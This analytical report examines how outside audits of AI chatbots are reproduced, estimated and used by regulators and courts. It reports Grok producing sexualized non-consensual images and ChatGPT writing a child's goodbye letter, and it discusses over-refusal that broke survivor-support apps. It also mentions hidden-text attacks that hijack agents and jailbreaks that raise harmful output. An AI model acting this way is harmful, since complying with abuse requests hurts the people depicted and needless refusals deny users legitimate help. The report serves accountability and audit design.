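xAI repaired some routes to Grok before others. In early January 2026, Grok was producing large numbers of sexualized images of real women and some children on the social network X. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users, but Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app remained open to everyone. On 14 January X announced wider restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people, as Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually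 explicit image generation in Grok*, reported.

Nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another to Grok and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, often telling it that the person hadn't consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

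Reuters couldn't tell whether the 14-point fall in compliance came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. If the requests are treated as independent, the interval for the difference runs from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 3, so chance could explain it. But Grok still complied two-thirds of the time, so xAI had plainly not fixed the problem generally. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X had stopped producing the earlier flood of images, so an auditor who tested only that account would have reported that the problem was fixed.

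Other companies have announced changes that no one has been able to link to a particular audit. In 2025 Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm with minors, and OpenAI promised parental controls within 120 days, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. When Common Sense Media later criticized how chatbots handle teenagers' mental health, a Meta spokesperson told Education Week (2025) that the test came before "important updates". Auditors can better check such a claim by sending the same prompts before and after an update, as Common Sense Media did with ChatGPT for Teens.

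A re-test should also include harmless prompts, because a company can lower its failure rate by making the chatbot refuse more. *Google's new AI model harms victim support*, published by Techzine, reports that a 2025 update to Gemini appeared to disable the settings developers use to adjust its safety filters. Apps that help survivors of sexual violence stopped working properly. The update might have looked like an improvement in a re-test that used only harmful prompts.

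### What only the company can check

A company can look up which version of its model produced an answer, along with the hidden instructions, filters and search results involved. It can often run the prompt again under the same conditions, unless it has deleted the records or retired the model. It has to find the conversation first, so an auditor should save the session identifier as well as the text.

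The company can also estimate how many real users meet the failure. Suppose an audit finds that Alder, the imaginary chatbot, gives dangerous diet advice in 12 of 40 conversations with invented teenagers, or 30%. The company searches a week of logs and finds 100,000 conversations about dieting on teenagers' accounts. Raters read a random 400 and find 12 failures:

100,000 × 12/400 = 3,000 failures a week

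The estimate is 3,000 teenagers' conversations a week, with a 95% interval of about 1,700 to 5,200. The rate in real use is 3%, a tenth of the audit's, because the auditor chose harder prompts. The company could truthfully call the audit unrepresentative, but that many conversations a week is still a serious problem. The search may also have missed some, so raters should check a random sample of the conversations it did not return.

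Google's and Meta's statements to AFP included no such estimate. Publishing a total wouldn't identify anyone, though companies' legitimate concern about users' privacy is a reason to restrict who reads the conversations.

### Reporting flaws as security researchers do

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes the finding. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a similar system for flaws in machine learning models, with a public catalogue like the one for security bugs.

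The method needs some adapting because a security bug is usually either present in a version or not, while a chatbot may fail on a prompt one time in five. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which pays people who report certain flaws, sets a minimum success rate for attacks that use hidden text on a web page to hijack a user's AI agent. They must work at least 50% of the time to qualify (OpenAI, 2026). This excludes flukes, but also an attack that works 20% of the time, which would hijack about 200 of every 1,000 agents that read the page.

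Most of the failures that journalists and campaign groups find would probably not qualify for the program either. OpenAI excludes ways around its content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, and it does not mention ordinary factual errors.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The forms had between four and about 20 required fields, and only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. Developers said they needed to know the model, version, access route and location, but of these details, most forms included only the model's name. A researcher who found a flaw in several companies' chatbots had to fill in a separate form for each company.

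The researchers' own form, FLARE-AI, has six required fields and up to 30 in all, with space for session identifiers, steps for reproducing the flaw and statistical evidence. One report can go to several companies, security agencies and public databases. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* explains that a recipient can then fix the flaw or coordinate repairs among the affected companies. However, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), the form launched in July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations.

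Companies worry that easier reporting will bring them more bad reports. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that near-copies of the same report, each with a slightly different prompt, could flood the system. They suggested software that groups reports by meaning. A central collection of unrepaired flaws would also attract attackers. FLARE-AI doesn't keep one by default, and the person reporting a flaw decides who gets a copy of the report. It also refuses reports containing child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess, and directs people to the proper authorities.

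Private reporting before publication makes most sense when the prompts are dangerous. It suits a newspaper less well when a chatbot gives the wrong polling day in the week of an election, because voters need to know immediately. Advance notice also gives the company time to patch the chatbot's answers to the exact prompts reported. To check for a broader fix, an auditor can share the failures but hold back similar prompts for the re-test.

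Testers need legal protection whichever route they use. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs flaw-reporting programs for companies, published a standard promise that its customers can adopt. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if others bring claims against them over authorized work. The promise is voluntary and covers only systems that the company owns or controls. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* argued in 2024 that companies shouldn't have sole discretion over what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic had that discretion at the time.

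### Audits with inside access

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have inside access, and they grade such audits by how much confidence they justify. The lowest of their four "AI Assurance Levels" covers a particular AI system and provides little information about the rest of the company. The higher levels gradually widen to the whole company, including its security and unreleased models.

| Level | Length | Main access | What auditors could still miss |
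|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, and some internal information | Gaps between written policy and practice, and deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some model internals, test logs, incident records and staff interviews | Problems in systems they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | All models and processes, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
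| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend level 1 as a baseline for companies with the most capable models and level 2 as the next goal for the leaders. Level 1 was already possible in January 2026. They thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if investment began soon. They roughly estimate that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 about $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year.

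Audits by newspapers and campaign groups fall below level 1, because the testers see only what the public sees. They can still find things that a level 1 auditor would miss. For example, an auditor with three weeks of API access wouldn't discover that parental alerts fail in the app. At level 2, auditors also check that the models they test are the ones the company has deployed.

Auditors with inside access could also settle disputes that outsiders can't. An auditor could read Google's internal review of the violence prompts and confirm or reject its conclusion, without publishing the prompts or any trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, and publish a redacted report. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

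Independence is harder to arrange, since a company that picks and pays its auditor can pick a lenient one. The proposal calls for financial ties to be disclosed at every level and, from level 3, for someone other than the company to pay the auditor. Several of its writers work for organizations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably benefit if such audits became common. This is a reason to compare the cost of the audits with that of simpler measures, such as publishing usage estimates, though it doesn't weaken the case for checking companies' claims.

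### A procedure for the laboratory

A company that receives an audit could work through six steps. The example continues with Alder's 12 failures in 40 conversations about dieting.

1. Reproduce the failures. Staff find the original conversations in the logs, record the versions and settings, and run each prompt repeatedly on both that version and the current one. If they can no longer run the old version, they say so.
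2. Classify the claim. If the auditor says only that Alder can give dangerous advice to a teenager, one genuine answer proves it, and the company has no use for an argument about realistic prompts. That argument matters if the auditor says how often it happens. Staff should score the saved answers under the auditor's coding scheme before applying their own.
3. Estimate exposure from usage logs, as above. For a dangerous failure, repairs should start before the estimate is ready.
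4. Repair the cause. Blocking the reported prompts is reasonable as a stopgap, provided the company describes it as one.
5. Re-test on prompts that the repair team hasn't seen, preferably written by the auditor. The old and new versions should both answer them, along with a set of harmless questions on the same subject.
6. Publish the counts, versions and scoring rules, and give the auditor the answers to re-score. The company can withhold prompts that would help people do harm.

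Suppose the repaired Alder passes all 40 original prompts. On 300 unseen prompts, the old version fails 84 times (28%) and the new one 30 times (10%). On 100 harmless questions about food, refusals rise from two to nine. The company could announce that it had fixed every failure in the audit, which would be true but very misleading. It should report that the repair removed about two-thirds of the failures on unseen prompts and made Alder less useful for ordinary questions about food.

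## How regulators and courts use outside audits

A company can ignore an outside audit much more easily than it can ignore a regulator or a judge. Officials use audits in four ways, each with its own standard of evidence.

A regulator can treat an outside audit as a tip. It needs only a credible reason to open an inquiry, and one saved answer that its own staff can reproduce is enough. If the tip is wrong, the inquiry has wasted some time. Official bodies also run tests like this themselves. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, did so in November 2026 to show that certain failures can happen.

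Regulators also use audits as evidence of a systemic risk, meaning a harm that comes from the way a large service works and may reach many of its users. A single bad answer isn't enough to show such a risk, because the regulator needs to know who is affected, how badly and how often. A rough estimate of the frequency will usually do.

Lawmakers use audits to argue for new laws. No formal rule limits what they may read, so weak and strong figures end up in the same briefings. In slides hosted on Better Internet for Kids, a European Union site, CCDH reports that 80% of chatbots assisted would-be attackers in more than half of tests. The 80% means eight products out of ten, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a share of answers. Because a law can last for decades and a chatbot version often lasts for months, lawmakers should give most weight to failures that several audits have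 found in several companies' products.

To start a civil case in an American court, a plaintiff only has to allege facts that, if true, would show the defendant broke the law. A judge ruling on an early request to dismiss the case assumes those facts are true, so the plaintiff can quote an audit that nobody outside the auditing group has checked. If the judge lets the case proceed, each side can demand documents and data from the other in a stage called discovery, and the company's own logs may then replace the audit's estimate. At trial, the plaintiff normally has to prove that its claims are more likely true than not.

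### Three million images

One of CCDH's figures was put to most of these uses within a year. On 22 January 2026 the group estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images on X in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. By then Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigating, according to The New York Times (2026), so individual images had been enough to prompt them. That same month, more than 30 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of American states and territories, demanded to know how xAI would stop Grok making such images, according to the Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI*.

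The Times article, which included CCDH's estimate, was among the documents for a House Judiciary Committee meeting on 4 February. In March, Baltimore quoted the estimate in the fifth paragraph of a lawsuit (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026). On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits over Grok's images, and Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, referred to the same estimate (Willis, *Virginia sues SpaceX, Grok for AI-generated, nonconsensual sexualized images*, 2026).

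The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces part of CCDH's calculation. CCDH took a sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images, used AI to help sort them, and classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualized. It then applied that share to the total. If CCDH drew the sample at random, the margin of error is less than one percentage point, or about 30,000 images.

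The Times estimated that at least 41% of images from nearly the same period, or 1.8 million, were sexualized. Its count was deliberately cautious and included only images of women. The two estimates differ by 1.2 million images, about 40 times the sampling margin, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as sexualized. Either figure would support the claim that Grok produced such images in enormous numbers.

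The estimate of 23,000 images of children is less reliable. It implies about 100 such images in the sample, so chance alone gives an interval of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Because these images made up only 0.5% of the sample, even a low rate of false positives would matter. Software that wrongly flagged one in 400 of the other images would add about 50 false positives to the count. A person therefore needs to check every flagged image before a court relies on the total. But a handful of correctly flagged images would be enough to prove that Grok's safeguards had failed.

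The largest gap for the lawsuits is that CCDH didn't say how many of the images were made without the consent of the people shown, as an AFP story carried by SpaceDaily noted. The lawsuits concern only such images. Baltimore's complaint describes Elon Musk sharing a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, within CCDH's 11-day period. CCDH's method may well have classed a picture like that as sexualized, although Musk shared it himself and commented "Perfect."

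Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law. The court will have to decide whether a violation is an image, a misleading statement or a misled user, and CCDH's figure of 3 million isn't a reliable count of any of these.

CCDH's estimate supports Baltimore's main allegation, that X and xAI told consumers they prohibited such images while Grok was producing them. A very large count makes it hard to argue that the failures were isolated accidents. The estimate gives less support to the city's allegation that Baltimore residents saw the images, because CCDH did not count viewers.

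In a different defence, SpaceX's AI unit, which now runs Grok, told Newsweek that the people who made this material were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). CCDH's estimate can't test that claim because the group counted Grok's outputs, not users' prompts. The much smaller Reuters test can, because its reporters simply asked Grok, which complied with most of their 55 requests in mid-January.

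Three rival chatbots refused such requests, which makes it hard to argue that safeguards are impractical. Their refusals also support another of Virginia's allegations, quoted in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), that Musk's companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards". In court, 55 well-recorded requests might be more useful than an estimate of 3 million images.

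X, the defendant, sued CCDH in 2023 over the group's earlier research, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2024. X's lawyers will bring up the lawsuit if anyone from CCDH testifies, so the states have good reason to have someone else re-score the sample first.

### Oregon's case against OpenAI

On 17 November 2026, six days before the Grok suits, Oregon sued OpenAI for at least $2.035 billion, alleging that the company broke the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act by presenting ChatGPT as safe for children. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that eight other states had sued in October and that, according to Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, no particular incident in Oregon led to the suit. The case therefore relies more than most on incidents elsewhere and on other people's tests.

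*Oregon Says ChatGPT's Teen Safety Tools Don't Work* (Megaw, 2026) reports that Oregon's complaint cites Common Sense Media's audit of ChatGPT for Teens, including its findings on age detection. Some of the audit's tests can help Oregon because they bear on whether OpenAI's statements about its current product are true.

An out-of-date audit can still prove that a company had received a warning. CCDH says that *Fake Friend* is helping Oregon's case against OpenAI, and Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) refers to "multiple studies" in which ChatGPT exposed children to harmful messages and even wrote suicide notes. *Fake Friend* tested a model from July 2025, so it is poor evidence about a product launched in August 2026. But Oregon alleges that the violations were willful, which makes OpenAI's knowledge of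 the risks relevant, and OpenAI commented publicly on *Fake Friend* when it came out.

The wording of OpenAI's promise about parental alerts will probably matter as much as the test results. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) says that when the company's system and reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm, "parents may be notified". A sample screen in the same document tells parents that if OpenAI detects certain serious concerns, "we will notify you". A few missing alerts are consistent with "may" but harder to reconcile with "will", although OpenAI could reply that its system hadn't detected anything. Parents who signed up in 2026 may also have seen different wording.

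According to OPB's summary of the complaint, ChatGPT for Teens "did not alert parents" when a young user asked about topics such as suicide or eating disorders. This is too broad, since Common Sense Media's testers received two alerts on an account with weeks of sensitive conversations.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media disagree about whether the new accounts that produced no alerts had been linked to a parent's account for long enough. OpenAI's records should settle the dispute, and Oregon can demand them if the case reaches discovery.

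An audit can't support damages close to $2.035 billion for Oregon. By the complaint's estimate, ChatGPT has hundreds of thousands of users in the state. To calculate damages, Oregon would need to know how many of them ChatGPT harmed and what that harm cost the state, and auditors can't find out either by posing as teenagers in conversations with the chatbot.

In reply to the suit, Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told OPB that work on ChatGPT's protections would continue, with advice from experts. He mentioned parental controls and break reminders but didn't address the individual test results.

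### "Safety Not Found"

CCDH published another test of ChatGPT, *Safety Not Found*, in the same month. Its researchers again posed as children, this time to test OpenAI's promises about parental notifications, self-harm and emotional dependence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which calls the group the Center for Countering Digital Harm, reports that 41% of the answers were harmful. The share was 82% when the researchers used simple techniques to get around the safeguards. ChatGPT also wrote a "final goodbye" letter for an invented 13-year-old, and parents almost never received a notification when a child seemed to be in crisis.

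Reporting the two percentages separately was right, because children who ask directly and children determined to get an answer are different groups.

However, Newsroom America's account of the announcement doesn't give the number of prompts or repeats, the type of account, the coding scheme or a response from OpenAI. If the 41% came from 60 different prompts, its margin of error would be about 12 points, and with 600 it would be about 4. Readers also can't tell whether ChatGPT has improved since *Fake Friend* found 53%, because the prompts may have been easier or harder. The examples are stronger evidence that ChatGPT can still respond to a child this way. If the saved conversation with the goodbye letter is genuine, that claim hardly depends on the percentages.

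CCDH said that the stakes are too high for safeguards "to fail even once". That is an understandable goal, but it would make a poor legal standard because no test could show that a chatbot had met it. A law could instead set a maximum failure rate for a specified kind of prompt, which a test can check.

### What a judge asks of an expert

A party in an American trial usually can't rely on a campaign group's report alone to prove its findings, because courts treat the report as hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom. Someone who understands the test generally has to testify and answer the other side's questions.

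Before that, the judge decides whether the expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear about. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other experts have reviewed it before publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether written standards control how people apply it
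- whether specialists in the field generally accept it

Judges weigh these factors, and a method can pass without meeting all of them. The suits against OpenAI and over Grok are also in state courts, which have their own rules. Maryland's highest court adopted the *Daubert* approach in 2020, and Oregon's has drawn on it since 1995, but Virginia's courts have never formally adopted it.

The "error rate" in *Daubert* is how often the method gives a wrong result, not how often the chatbot fails. When CCDH reports that 53% of ChatGPT's answers were harmful, a judge would want to know how often its raters call a harmless answer harmful and how often they miss a harmful one. An auditor can estimate these rates only if independent raters have coded a sample of the same answers. An opposing lawyer could easily challenge the EBU's study, which gave no measure of agreement between raters.

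Habits that take little effort also help auditors with most of the other considerations. An auditor who has published the prompts and saved every answer can show that others can test the method. A coding scheme dated before the first prompt is a written standard. Peer review is harder for newspapers and charities, which usually publish within weeks, but they could ask an academic to re-score the answers before a trial.

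An expert who testifies only that a failure happened faces fewer of these problems. The main question is then whether the record is authentic. Someone has to explain who typed the prompt, on which account and when, and show that nobody has edited the answer.

### Testers who never meant to rent

American courts have long accepted evidence from people who pretend to be customers. In housing discrimination cases, a civil rights group sends two testers to ask about the same flat. Their stated incomes and circumstances match, but one is black and the other is white. If the agent tells only the white tester that the flat is available, race is the most likely reason.

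The Supreme Court settled whether such testers can sue in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982). A black tester said that a company near Richmond, Virginia, had repeatedly told her it had no vacancies, while it told a white tester that it had some. The company argued that she had lost nothing, because she had never wanted a flat. The Court ruled that she could sue because Congress had given everyone a right to truthful information about housing, whatever their reason for asking.

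The same reasoning helps auditors answer the complaint that their teenage users are invented. The chatbot still gave the response, even though the auditor was deliberately posing as a teenager. Auditors could also send identical prompts from two new accounts that differ only in registered age. This would test a claim about teen protections far better than a teenager's account alone.

But the comparison fails because an agent who lies to a tester breaks the law at that moment, whereas a chatbot's bad answer to a tester usually doesn't break any law by itself. So the plaintiff still has to connect the answer to a promise the company made to the public, or to harm to a real user.

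The other difference is that a chatbot's answers to the same prompt vary randomly. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to a certain prompt 30% of the time, whatever the account's age. By chance alone, exactly one of the two accounts will get a harmful answer in 42% of pairs (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). A single pair therefore proves very little, and an auditor needs dozens. Housing researchers also need many pairs to measure how common discrimination is. For its 2012 study, the US housing department ran more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas.

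### Powers to demand answers

Regulators outside the United States rely less on lawsuits and more on powers to question companies. Audits can tell them which questions to ask.

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, public health and children, and pay for a yearly independent audit. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

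The EU's Digital Services Act applies more clearly to some chatbots than others. Grok operates inside X, which the Commission designated as a very large online platform in 2023, and Willis notes that EU regulators began investigating X over Grok's images in January 2026. A chatbot with its own website doesn't obviously count as a platform, because it doesn't publish what its users write, but it may count as a search engine if it searches the web. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, but the law's heaviest duties begin only after the Commission designates a service.

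Designation matters to auditors because it lets some of them request the company's data. Since October 2025, academic researchers have been able to apply through a national regulator for non-public data from designated services. They must be independent of commercial interests, say who funds them and study systemic risks. Newspapers would usually not qualify. A researcher with non-public data could find out what share of real conversations resembles an audit's prompts, the figure outside audits most often lack. Non-profit groups can ask for data that is already publicly accessible. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data.

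The EU's AI Act regulates the models that chatbots run on. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must test them for systemic risks, including with adversarial prompts, and report serious incidents. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets the Commission enforce these duties from 2 August 2026 and evaluate models itself. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model. Outside audits have no special status under the Act, though the panel could use them. API tests of dangerous capabilities fit the Act better than tests for failures that exist only in an app, such as a parental alert that never arrives.

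In Canada, researchers designed an audit around Bill C-34 while it was still a proposal. The bill lists seven categories of online harm. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit Technical Brief* (2026), the Media Ecosystem Observatory's audit tested six of them in English and French, and left out child sexual abuse material because of its legal status. Lawmakers can compare such results directly with the text of the bill. But auditors who work this way look only for harms already on the list, and a bill creates no duties until Parliament passes it.

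Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can order companies to explain how they protect users. It sent such orders to four AI companion services, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. eSafety found from their answers that none had a robust way to check ages. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi didn't direct users to help when they detected self-harm in a prompt. Chub AI and Nomi also weren't checking the inputs and outputs of all their models for unlawful or harmful material.

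An outside tester could have found the missing advice about self-harm in an hour, but could not have established that the companies weren't running the checks, because an absent filter looks the same from outside as one that failed to react. A regulator can ask the companies directly, but it depends on honest answers. Audits are a cheap way to catch a company that overstates how well a safeguard works, so the two methods work best together.

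### How much weight each design deserves

The four kinds of claim need different designs, and officials can match their response to what an audit has actually established.

| Claim | Minimum design | Weight it deserves | Fitting official step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A full saved answer with its version record, which someone outside the group has checked | High for "this can happen", none for how often | Question the company, order it to keep its records, open an inquiry |
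| Prevalence | A few hundred different prompts from a described source, sent through the app, with an interval and two blinded raters | Moderate for prompts of that kind, low for everyday use without usage data | Demand logs and a risk assessment |
| Comparison | The same prompts, dates, accounts and scoring for each product | High if the gap is large, low for neighbouring ranks | Inspect the worst performer, and ask why it lacks a safeguard that others have |
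| Trend | Shared prompts and scoring, with old and new versions tested side by side | Low unless the versions overlap | Check a promised repair, review whether a law is working |

In this table, a prevalence figure alone doesn't justify a fine. A regulator should have the company's own data by the time it calculates a penalty.

Common Sense Media's audit of ChatGPT for Teens does fairly well. Megaw's chart shows that 74% of the answers to its 201 crisis prompts included a crisis or medical resource. The interval for the 26% that didn't is about 20% to 32%, so it is sound to say that "about a quarter" of answers to prompts like these lack a resource. A lawyer for OpenAI would point out that the same chart shows 94% of answers encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult. The coding scheme didn't count that as a resource, so a judge should see both figures.

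The audit's claim about change over time is weaker. Treating the two rounds as independent gives an interval of about 1 to 19 points for the ten-point fall in answers that named a hotline. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* calls the launch "a natural experiment", but the underlying model may have changed at the same time. The cause matters less to a court than to a scientist, because OpenAI had promised "stronger built-in safety protections", and if teenagers saw fewer hotlines afterwards, it makes little difference to them which component was responsible. Oregon could reasonably use the result to demand OpenAI's larger dataset, which the company says shows the opposite.

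The Canadian audit's pooled rate should carry almost no weight as a measure of prevalence, because every conversation was an attempt to make a chatbot misbehave. Its comparison between chatbots deserves a lot of weight, since chance can't explain the 60-point gap between Claude and the other two chatbots tested through the API. A legislator can fairly conclude that much stronger safeguards are possible, but should then ask how many harmless requests those safeguards would lead a chatbot to refuse. The audit can't answer that question because it tested only attacks.

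### Weak figures and unaffordable standards

Officials can cause harm by acting on a weak figure. A regulator that mistakes a failure rate on trick questions for the rate in everyday use may force a company to fix a rare problem, and the quickest fix is often to make the chatbot refuse more requests. Those refusals may hurt people like the survivors whose apps stopped working after Google's 2025 Gemini update. A weak figure can also undermine a strong case in court, because a jury that learns an expert's headline number was inflated may stop believing the saved conversations too.

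Regulators can also demand too much rigour. If they considered only audits with a representative sample of real conversations, no outsider could qualify, because the companies hold the logs. Few outsiders could afford an inside audit either. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most limited kind they describe would cost at least $300,000. Companies could then dismiss every outside finding as unscientific while withholding the data that would settle the question. Google came close to this when it objected that NPR's queries were "rare".

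The burden of providing evidence should therefore shift to the company as a case proceeds. One verified failure reported by a charity is enough for a regulator to ask questions. If the company replies that the failure is rare, it should have to show how rare, with counts that officials can check. Regulators can also pay for the steps that small auditors skip. Two independent raters who spend ten minutes on each of 300 saved answers need 100 hours in total, a large expense for a campaign group but a trivial one for a state suing for $2 billion.
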